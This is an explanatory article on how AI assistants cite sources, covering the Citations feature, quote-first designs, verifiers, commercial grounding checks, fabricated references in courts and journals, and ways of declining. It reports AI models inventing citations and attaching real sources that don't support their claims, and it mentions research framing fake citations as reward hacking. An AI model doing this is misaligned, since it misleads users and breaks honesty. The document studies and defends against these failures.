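4. The system converts that record into data. The answer comes back in pieces, and a piece can carry a list of citations, each with the document's title, a location and the quoted text.

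Suppose the handbook contained only these two sentences: "You can take up to four weeks a year for each child. The first week is on full pay." In a plain text file, a passage's location is a range of characters.

| Piece of the answer | Quoted text | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to four weeks for each child | You can take up to four weeks a year for each child. | 0 | 53 |
| the first of them on full pay | The first week is on full pay. | 53 | 83 |

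Character positions start at 0, and the end position is the one just after the quotation and any trailing space. PDF citations use page numbers, which start at 1. The end page is not part of the citation, so one that starts at 12 and ends at 13 refers only to page 12. A developer who includes the end page will send readers to an extra page. Citations to custom blocks use a range of block numbers, starting at 0.

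The quoted text comes from the document itself, so the model can't misquote it, and developers don't pay for it as model output. The feature can't cite images or scanned PDFs that contain no extractable text, so a company whose older policies exist only as scans would have to convert them to text first.

For developers who want separate fields to put into a form, such as the number of weeks and the rate of pay, the documentation also recommends asking for one line per field and then checking that each has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither. If the prompt demands only JSON, a data format for programs, the request will succeed but may return few citations or none. A staff assistant that is supposed to cite sources therefore needs a rule for claims that arrive without one. It could withhold the claim, but it shouldn't then tell the employee that the handbook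 doesn't cover the question, because a missing citation doesn't show that.

Anthropic reported that in its own tests the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives. Endex, a customer that builds software for financial firms, said that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero and that references per response rose by 20%. Both companies have an interest in the product, and Endex's figures don't measure how often the quoted sentences supported the claims.

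Consumer chat products usually send readers to a web page instead. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared nine of them in July 2025, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. All nine put references in the running text, eight gave web links, and seven showed a preview or other detail when the user hovered over a reference. With Citations, the developer decides what to display and can show the exact source sentence beside the claim.

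### Sources found after the answer is written

A system can also write the answer first, then search the collection for a passage that matches each sentence and attach it as a citation. Gao and colleagues tested this method by having ChatGPT answer from memory and attaching the closest passage to each sentence. Citation recall and precision were both 26.7%, far below the figures for markers written from retrieved passages. The answers were almost as accurate, covering 38.3% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for answers written from retrieved passages. The matching was weak because the passage closest in meaning to a sentence is often on the same subject but doesn't establish the same fact.

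Later systems let the model read documents before it drafts, then add citations in a separate step. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) found that this approach captured more of the expected citations than having the model cite as it writes, with competitive correctness. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a small add-on to the open model Granite 3.2 8B that cites sources for answers another model has written. On answers by Llama 3.1 70B, the add-on had higher precision than Llama's own citations (65.9% against 58.1%) but lower recall (54.8% against 61.4%). Operators can therefore use a much smaller model to add citations to answers from a model that cites badly.

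The typical failure is to search only for text that supports the draft answer. If the draft answer is that parental leave is unpaid, the system may find an introductory line saying that such leave is "normally unpaid" and miss the paragraph that grants a week on full pay. The employee then gets a wrong answer supported by a real quotation.

### Quotations chosen first

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early attempt at DeepMind to build answers around exact quotations. The model wrote a claim, the title of a document and a quotation. While it wrote the quotation, the software allowed only words that continued an exact passage in the source, so it could not misquote. Human raters judged 80% of its answers to a set of search-engine questions to be both plausible and supported. When the system declined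 the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, this rose to 90% of the remaining answers. But GopherCite wrote the claim before the quotation, and its training rewarded quotations that agreed with the claim. Menick and colleagues note that nothing ensured the claim was based on the quotation.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that selects source passages before writing the text, rather than finding citations afterward. The model first picks out short spans from the documents, such as "four weeks per child in any one year" and "the first week is on full pay". It then groups the spans that belong in the same sentence and writes one sentence per group, based on that group's spans and the sentences already written. The group's spans become the sentence's citation. The model also receives the surrounding document as input,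 so it can still use material outside the spans it picked.

Slobodkin and colleagues compared this method with ALCE-style markers, using Google's Gemini for both. On long answers to questions, it cut the cited text per sentence from about 2,150 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 65 and raised the share of supported sentences from 49.8% to 78.7%. A variant that planned and wrote the sentences in one step raised that share to 89.3%. On summaries of several documents, the method cut citations from 844 tokens to 93, but the share of supported sentences fell from 88.7% to 79.5%. People needed less than half as much effort to check facts with the shorter citations. The method may therefore still be worth using for summaries, but only if something else catches the extra unsupported sentences.

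Other designs take quotations directly from the source instead of from the model's output. *Deterministic Quoting* describes a method that Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, developed for healthcare. Each chunk of source text gets a unique label. The model cites the label, and an ordinary program discards any quotation the model wrote, looks up the label and inserts the original text in a blue box. If the label doesn't exist, the program treats the quotation as invalid. In Invetech's own small test of 60 cases, every boxed quotation was exact and 92% were relevant; the rest presumably came from the wrong passage. False statements outside the box fell from 12% to 2%.

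*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) answers questions with lines from the source document instead of prose written by the model. The system numbers every line of a document, the model returns the numbers of the lines that answer the question, and a program prints those lines. Ive and colleagues tried this on hospital and national health guidelines and mention HR policies as another use. This method did better than asking the model to copy sentences, and its output contained up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. It worked best on documents written as short instructions.

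Printing exact lines from the source can mislead by omission. If the handbook says on one line that the first week is on full pay and on the next that this applies only after a year's service, printing only the first line misleads the employee. The result can also read awkwardly. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, offer a compromise in which the model drafts a template for the answer and the system fills it with exact sentences from the source.

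### Why a valid pointer does not prove support

A program can confirm that a document exists and that the quoted words appear on the cited page, but deciding whether those words establish the claim takes further judgement. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) separately checked whether citations were real and whether they supported the claims in biomedical answers by three open models. Most citations led to real papers or trial records, except those from GLM-5.1, which invented many. Among 4,649 real citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%.

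A citation can be hard to check if its link is too broad. A link to a 90-page handbook may be technically correct, but an employee still has to find the relevant paragraph. It can also be unclear which statements a citation marker covers. Liu and colleagues point out that a marker after two statements could cover both or only the second.

Shorter citations are quicker to check, but they can lose important context. The meaning of "The first week is on full pay" depends on whether it appears under the heading "Adoption leave", and a system that cites single sentences may not show the heading. Developers using Anthropic's feature can avoid this problem by sending each handbook paragraph as a custom block that includes its heading. Invetech similarly recommends chunks about a paragraph long, with boundaries that make sense to a reader.

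Merged claims put a supported fact and an unsupported one in the same sentence. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Claude Opus 5, which advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but not the start time. Unsupported additions like this made up 347 of the 401 shortfalls they found in that model's quoted claims. Merging also distorts the scores. If the staff assistant wrote "You can take four weeks, with three weeks' notice" and cited only the paragraph on weeks, recall would count the whole sentence as unsupported. Split into two sentences, the same claims would score one out of two.

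Models also draw conclusions that go beyond the source. Zhang and colleagues found models turning a weak recommendation into a strong one, extending advice about one group of patients to everyone, and presenting an association as a cause. In a handbook, "managers may approve a week's pay" could become "you will get a week's pay". *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found the same tendency when it gave six AI systems a set of papers and asked whether a research question had already been studied. The systems made 38 claims that a supplied paper closely matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of them. With so few claims, the true rate is very uncertain, and the study's interval runs from 38% to 100%.

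A quotation can fully support a claim and still come from an outdated document. A date beside the citation would help a reader notice, for example, that the passage predates a change in the law. Developers using Anthropic's citations feature have to show the date themselves, because the model receives the title and background notes they send with a document but cannot cite them. Invetech also warns that a collection may hold several revisions of one document. Unless each revision has a distinct label, a program could look up the right section in the wrong year's handbook.

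### How often citations support the claims

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Each question starts a three-turn conversation, and models must cite sources for their factual claims in every area except coding. An AI judge retrieves the sources, including PDFs, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't contain what the model attributed to it. The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the content was supported.

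Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and search averaged 38.2%. These averages combine rates per claim with a rate per response for coding, where the benchmark marks a whole response as wrong if it contains any invented package or function. For the three subjects with cited claims, the averages are about 31% for Opus and 46% for GPT-5.2.

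For questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues also separated the two kinds of failure.

| Model | Wrong reference | Content not in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search largely stopped the models from inventing references, but many of their claims still cited real references that didn't support them, partly because the models often couldn't open the PDFs they found. This problem matters less for a company that supplies its own documents. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn of a conversation also reappeared later.

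Those models date from late 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested newer ones in conditions closer to a staff assistant's. They generated 222 questions from four clinical guidelines, gave every model the same retrieved sections, and asked for a word-for-word quotation after each claim. An AI judge then decided whether the quotations alone supported every detail of each claim. Its verdicts agreed closely with two human annotators' on a sample of 70 cases. The table shows six of the 14 models. Each figure is a share of all the claims the model made.

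| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | Fully supported after adding text from the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

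Claude Opus 5 quoted almost flawlessly, but more than 60% of its claims lacked full support. Judging by the last column, most of these claims probably came from the guidelines, and the model had quoted too little. Its long sentences explain some of the gap with GPT-5.4, but Opus also scored lower on claims of similar length. Its score of 37.1% isn't comparable with the roughly 69% of Opus 4.5's claims that passed in HalluHard, where support could come from anywhere in the cited source. It also doesn't measure Anthropic's Citations feature, because Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary prompt with all the models.

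In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests of the companies' models. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. Many other claims were supported by a source cited elsewhere in the answer, or by one the system had found but not cited. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any source the researchers could trace, and these were the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation.

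Misplaced and incomplete citations are probably easier to fix than claims with no support anywhere. When Zhang and colleagues changed their prompt to require quotations for every point in a sentence, most models improved, though a gap remained. A product could also have the model write one claim per sentence, or show the sentences on either side of a quotation. Unsupported claims need a different remedy, and the clinical test may understate how common they are, since all of its questions came from the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues expect that models could do worse when the documents lack the answer.

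## Checking a draft answer before the user sees it

Language models add unsupported claims even when they have the source text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise supplied documents. In October 2026, it listed hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate, 5.6%. An operator therefore can't count on the next model to solve the problem, and may want a verifier to check each draft.

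### From draft to verdict

The system splits the draft into claims, matches each one to evidence and scores how well the evidence supports it. It then keeps, rewrites or deletes each claim, or withholds the whole answer. Suppose a company's staff handbook allows four weeks of parental leave a year per child, with the first week on full pay. The company's AI assistant drafts this answer: "You can take up to four weeks this year for each child, and the first two are on full pay. You can carry unused weeks into next year."

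| Claim | Closest evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four weeks this year for each child | "four weeks a year per child" | Supported | Keep |
| The first two weeks are on full pay | "the first week is on full pay" | Contradicted | Rewrite as "the first week", then check again |
| Unused weeks carry over | None | Unsupported | Delete |

If what remains doesn't answer the question, the system should abstain, as the World Bank's AVA does when its verifier's scores are low.

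A single score for the whole draft can hide one wrong claim among several right ones. In *GauntletScore*'s news-summary example, a system that checked each summary piece by piece caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while a single model reading each summary whole caught 21. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a language model to split the text into claims, with instructions to copy each one word for word. A model that paraphrases might correct an error in the process, and the verifier would then approve the corrected claim while the user still sees the original error.

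Splitting a response into claims seems fairly reliable. Two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). Only one claim misstated the original response, but another 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. For example, a verifier that sees only "It is paid for the first week" could wrongly match "it" to maternity leave.

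The system can check a claim against the passage it cites or against everything the search retrieved. Doing both is useful, because if the cited passage doesn't support the claim but another retrieved passage does, the system should replace the citation rather than delete the claim.

The score that takes the least compute measures closeness of meaning. The filter in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and takes the highest result over all passages. But two sentences can be close in meaning and still contradict each other, as with "the first two weeks are on full pay" and "the first week is on full pay". This may be one reason the filter had to delete more than half of all claims to reach its 90% target. *VeriGraph* (2026) avoids confusing relevance with support by having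 its judge assess separately whether the evidence is relevant to the claim and whether it is sufficient to support it.

### How verifiers work, and how often they are right

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first establishes the second. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to do the same task. One prompt, from *ThinknCheck* (2026), instructs the model to use only facts in the document, reason briefly and finish with "YES" or "NO". Small specialised checkers learn the task from examples of supported and unsupported claims, often generated by another model. MiniCheck (2024), trained this way, matched GPT-4 at a much smaller size. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for a typed question instead of writing text.

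Developers compare verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have marked whether a document supports a claim. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the usual measure, balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught)

Random guessing scores 50%. The open model Qwen3-32B scored 77.6% in October 2025. By mid-November 2026 the best published score was 79.45%, from a decision model called nimble-v4-max, so progress over the year was slow.

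GauntletScore scored 79.51%, which is not statistically different from nimble-v4-max's score. It combines three models from different companies and accepts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it, but they froze the system before the test and published its verdict on every claim. They also ran its component models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

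| Verifier | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The overall scores are within about two points of each other, but the errors differ a lot. Model A misses nearly a third of unsupported claims, and the frontier model wrongly rejects a fifth of the supported ones. An operator choosing a verifier needs to know both error rates.

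Accuracy also depends on the text. On the full test, GauntletScore scored 87.8% on RAGTruth, the dataset closest to a grounded assistant's work. It scored only 60.0% on ExpertQA, where the leading systems all score about the same. A company would have to label some of its own answers to find out which dataset its handbook resembles.

The system skipped the slower frontier model when both decision models confidently found a claim supported, and these verdicts were right 98.7% of the time. This could save money, but only on about a fifth of the claims.

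### Ten claims, one verifier

Small per-claim error rates add up over an answer. Suppose an answer has ten claims, and the verifier wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and misses 10% of unsupported ones. Assume that its errors on different claims are independent.

If all ten claims are supported, the chance that none is flagged is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of fully supported answers get at least one false flag. If one of the ten is unsupported, the answer passes unflagged only when the verifier misses that claim and clears the other nine, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.95⁹, or about 6%.

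Those rates are better than any in the previous table. Under the same assumption, the measured rates give much worse results.

| Verifier | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims missed | Fully supported answers with a false flag | Answers with one unsupported claim that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| GauntletScore | 17.5% | 22.5% | 85% | 4% |
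| Decision model A | 10.5% | 32.2% | 67% | 12% |

In practice, the verifier's errors probably aren't independent. If it misreads one section of the handbook, it will tend to flag every claim that rests on that section, so false flags will be concentrated in fewer answers. With a 5% false-flag rate, the share of fully supported answers that get a flag could range from 5%, if the errors always occur together, to 50%, if no answer gets more than one. Clustering also changes the 6% figure, which can't exceed 10% because the verifier misses the unsupported claim only 10% of the time.

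How the product handles a flag matters as much as how often the verifier raises one. Suppose a verifier with the rates in the worked example checks 100 ten-claim answers, of which 80 are fully supported and 20 each contain one unsupported claim.

| | Block any answer with a flag | Delete only the flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 49 | 100 |
| Shown answers with an unsupported claim | 1.3 | 2 |
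| Supported claims lost, out of 980 | 490 | 49 |

Blocking an answer loses ten times as many supported claims as deleting single claims does, and prevents less than one extra bad answer. Errors also make up a slightly larger share of the answers shown with blocking (2.6% against 2%), because it removes so many good answers. Deleting single claims is therefore the better default for long answers. Blocking makes more sense when an answer has only one or two claims, or when an error does so much more harm than an abstention that even a small reduction in the number of errors justifies losing half the answers.

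Deleting a sentence can make a correct answer wrong by removing a condition, just as quoting a single line from a handbook can. For example, if the verifier wrongly flags the sentence that limits full pay to staff with a year's service, and the system deletes it, a new employee will wrongly expect a week's full pay. A system can reduce this risk by keeping or deleting a rule and its conditions together.

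Adding a second verifier can also reduce false flags. If it has the same error rates as the first, their mistakes are independent, and both must flag a claim before the system acts, only 2.5% of fully supported ten-claim answers lose anything. However, 19% of unsupported claims then get through, up from 10%. Hobbs and Hinson saw a milder form of this trade-off when they compared their system with the frontier model alone.

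### Commercial grounding checks

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell developers three rather different verifiers, documented in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* and Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*.

| Service | What it scores | Threshold | What the user sees after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock contextual grounding check | The whole response, once for grounding in the source and once for relevance to the question | The operator sets each, from 0 to 0.99 | A message the operator wrote in advance, or the original response if the operator chose only to record failures |
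| Google check grounding | Each sentence, and the answer as a whole | 0.6 by default, for attaching a citation | Up to the developer; the unsupported sentence comes back without a citation |
| Microsoft groundedness detection | The text as grounded or ungrounded; a slower mode explains which parts failed | None to set in the fast mode, which gives a yes-or-no verdict | Up to the developer, who can ask for a corrected text |

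Amazon's grounding and relevance scores detect different faults. If the source gives the capitals of Britain and Japan and the user asks about Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding, and "The capital of UK is London" fails on relevance. A response fails if either score is below its threshold. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational products on its newer "Standard" tier. The default tier, "Classic", lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Updating the settings without naming the tier switches the system back to Classic, where the same response can score differently and a threshold tuned for Standard may no longer fit.

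Some products display an answer word by word as the model writes it. In these products, the user can see an entire answer before Amazon's check marks it as irrelevant.

Google's service counts each sentence as one claim and requires the evidence to support all of it. In Google's example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation because only Winslet appeared in *Titanic*. The overall score approximates the share of claims with support, so it is a poor basis for blocking answers. An answer with nine supported claims and one invented one should score around 0.9 and pass most thresholds. To catch the invented claim, a developer needs the optional score for each claim. According to Google Cloud, the check takes less than half a second, which is quick enough to run on every answer.

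Microsoft's correction feature, still in preview, rewrites text that conflicts with the source, but it can drop details the user needs. In one of Microsoft's own examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the draft answer is 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The figure now matches the source, but the answer omits the date, so a customer who asks in 2026 can't tell that the rate is old. A verifier that checks only whether the source supports the claim might well accept the corrected answer.

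A milder option than any of these is to leave ungrounded claims in the answer and mark them. Contextual AI's *Enable Groundedness Score* describes a setting that shows them in yellow. A claim flagged by mistake therefore stays in the answer, but the warning only works if the user notices the colour and knows what it means.

### Does the source exist, and do the quoted words match?

A program can catch some errors without judging meaning. It can check whether a cited case, paper or DOI (the permanent identifier publishers give an article) exists, compare the title and authors with the record, and search the source text for the quoted words.

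Checking that a cited passage exists is easy when an assistant uses a fixed collection of documents. The operator has a complete list of them, so a citation to paragraph 9.4 of a handbook that ends at 9.3 is certainly wrong, and the system can reject it automatically.

An assistant that cites sources outside a fixed collection has no complete list to check them against, so its lookups need a third result, "unverifiable", besides "real" and "fabricated". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) classified 40,840 citations written by language models and recorded 35.4% as unverifiable. Academic indexes don't cover American case law, so a court decision missing from them may still exist. The study looked up legal citations in CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, but also recorded a citation as unverifiable when that search failed.

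The lookup also has to compare the name, because an incorrect citation can still lead to a real record. One ChatGPT model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the decision at volume 995, page 348 of the Federal Reporter, Second Series is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on 104 references from three academic documents. Their manual check found problems in 33 references, ranging from wrong DOIs to works nobody could find, and judged the other 71 sound.

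| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even with Hallucinator, the most precise of the five, only about half of the flags were right. The false flags came from badly extracted references and gaps in the databases, among other causes. In ordinary papers, where far fewer than a third of references have problems, an even larger share of flags would be false. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found this in the literature on computing education, where manual checking confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as hallucinated. An automatic "not found" is therefore a good reason to check a reference again before telling a user that the source is fake.

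### Fabricated references in courts and journals

The best-documented examples of unchecked citations come from courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief with at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, they submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The count reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,292 on 12 November. Some of that growth may reflect courts and readers looking harder. The database also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed,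 so it can't show how common fabrications are among all filings.

Newer models haven't reliably made fewer citation errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented or mismatched 1.23% of its case citations, while GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented or mismatched 6.57%. The newer models also cited more cases per document, many of them obscure, so there is more to check.

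Having a chatbot review a draft cannot replace looking up its citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. After further false citations, the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

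Scientific publishing has the same problem on a larger scale. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on four sites. Some references failed to match long before language models existed, because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier level. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references on those sites in 2025, projecting the last months of the year from the trend to August. The rate was 1.91% of references on SSRN, a site for social science and law, and 0.39% or less on the other three.

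The increase alone doesn't prove that a language model wrote any particular reference. But fields whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more of these references.

An audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to Badalova and Mayr's summary. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Peer review often misses fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 of them in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and three to five reviewers had read each paper. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

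Fabricated citations that aren't caught can make later lookups less reliable. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, now lists a growing number of works that don't exist, because real papers cite them. The same thing can happen in court. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) recounts a California dispute in which one lawyer cited two invented cases, the opposing firm repeated them, and a judge signed an order that included them. A lookup should therefore check for the work itself and not accept a mention elsewhere as proof that it exists.

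### Real sources that don't support the claim

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. Fabricated citations made up 53%, false quotations 20%, and misdescriptions of real decisions 26%. Checking that each cited case exists and searching for each quotation could in principle catch the first two groups. Lookups don't catch misdescriptions, because the decision is real and the citation is correct. Only someone who reads the decision will find the error.

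A system that checks only whether a cited case exists will miss false quotations. One filing gave the correct citation for *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision, and quoted it as saying "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The idea fits that line of cases, but the sentence doesn't appear in the opinion. If the system has the full opinion, a text search would catch this error, but it would miss an exact quotation that misleads by omission.

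Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether language models can tell if a cited page supports the passage that cites it. He took real citations from court opinions and briefs, then replaced the case in some and changed only the page number in others. Each model received the passage and the text of the cited page. The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the right subject.

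Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time, so a few of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim, but too few to explain the gap. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and flagged 4.1% of the sound citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and flagged 34.9%. Telling the models to check the specific page cited helped them catch more errors but also produced more false flags.

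Giving a checker more tools and more steps helps only partly. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and let it investigate excerpts from briefs, which took an average of 15.3 steps each. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Judging from its overall scores, only about four in ten of its flags were right. Some failures came from missing data, since the free sources often lack page numbers.

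A company handbook removes that last obstacle because the operator has the whole text, but the topical error is still possible. If a claim about pay during parental leave cites the paragraph on notice for parental leave, the source is real and the subject is right, and a verifier may pass it for the same reason Verma's models passed the wrong page. An operator can test for this by taking some good answers, moving their citations to neighbouring paragraphs of the handbook, and counting how many the verifier catches.

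## What users get when the system declines, and how they respond

When a draft fails its check, the assistant still has to show the user something, and many products use a fixed message. Drupal's *AI Answers* documents an add-on that gives websites a question-answering assistant, and the site owner writes the message it shows when it can't find an answer. A fixed message is safe because the model can't add a guess to it, but it can't include what the search did find or identify which part of the question caused the problem.

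### Seven ways to decline one question

Here is how each design would handle the parental leave question if the handbook gave the number of weeks but didn't mention pay.

| Design | What the employee sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare abstention | "I don't know." | The employee has no next step, and doesn't get the number of weeks either |
| Stated reason | "I searched the handbook and found nothing about pay during parental leave." | The number of weeks is still missing |
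| Partial answer | "You can take up to four weeks this year for each child (paragraph 7.2). I found nothing about pay." | A hurried reader may miss the second sentence |
| Closest passages | "I can't answer this. The closest paragraphs are 7.2, Length of parental leave, and 5.1, Pay during maternity leave." | The employee may apply the maternity rule to parental leave |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean parental leave, or maternity or paternity leave?" | It takes another turn, and the next response may be an abstention anyway |
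| Suggested rewording | "I can answer this instead: How many weeks of parental leave can I take each year?" | The employee still doesn't know about pay |
| Ordinary search results | A list of handbook sections that match "parental leave pay", with no generated text | The employee has to do the reading |

A product can combine several of these. For this question, the partial answer is the best starting point, because it gives the employee everything the handbook supports. The company could add a button that sends the question about pay to HR.

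The assistant's reason for declining has to match what happened. If a search of the employee handbook finds nothing about pay, the assistant should say "I found nothing about pay" rather than "The handbook doesn't cover pay," because the search may have missed the right paragraph. Different causes call for different next steps. If two editions of the handbook disagree, the assistant can show both passages with their dates. If the search service timed out, the employee should try again, and a message about missing evidence would send them to HR for no reason.

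A clarifying question is worth asking only if the possible replies lead to different responses. The system can test this by running the search for each reading of the user's question before it asks. If every reading leads it to abstain, it should decline at once. It can test suggested rewordings the same way, and offer only those it has already answered.

Ordinary search results are useful when the ranking is poor, as it was in the SAP project. A model that writes from the top passage will often be wrong in such cases, but a person scanning ten results may spot the right article in fourth place.

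Early evidence on wording comes from general chatbots. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial: brief with no reason, factual, opinionated and diverting. One study covered requests the model was technically unable to fulfil, and another covered requests that policy forbade. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. Applying that preference to a grounded product needs care, because an employee who asks about pay and gets a pleasant offer of help with notice periods still doesn't know whether they will be paid.

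The evidence for partial answers is less direct. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied safety refusals and found that people reacted better to partial compliance than to a flat refusal. A model that refuses for safety reasons withholds something it could say, whereas a grounded assistant has nothing more to give, so the finding applies only by analogy. It seems likely to carry over, because in both cases the user still gets something.

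### Labels set by the evidence

A model that writes its own abstention message can misdescribe the evidence, for example by presenting a maternity chapter as a partial answer about parental leave. EIN Presswire's *Answer Engine* (2026), a press release from the independent researcher Luke F. Walton, describes a small open-source tool that avoids this. The tool gives every answer one of four labels, based on the passages it retrieved instead of the model's choice. It also treats an invented source as an error.

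Applied to the parental leave question, the labels might work like this:

| Label | What the search found | What the employee sees |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Paragraphs on weeks and on pay | Both answers, each with a citation |
| Partial | A paragraph on weeks only | The number of weeks with a citation, and a note that the search found nothing on pay |
| Related material | A chapter on maternity leave | No answer, and a link to the chapter under its own title |
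| Not found | Nothing about leave | A statement that the search found nothing |

A staff assistant could assign these labels by splitting the question into parts and checking whether each part has a cited claim that passed the verifier. The answer is supported if every part has one and partial if only some do. If none does, the label depends on whether the search returned any passage above a minimum score.

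The rule takes the decision away from the model, but errors in the search or the verifier can still make the result wrong. A false flag from the verifier turns a supported answer into a partial one, and a paragraph missed by the search can turn it into "not found". Walton's documentation acknowledges that the design can keep ungrounded claims out of an answer but cannot certify that the search retrieved everything it should have.

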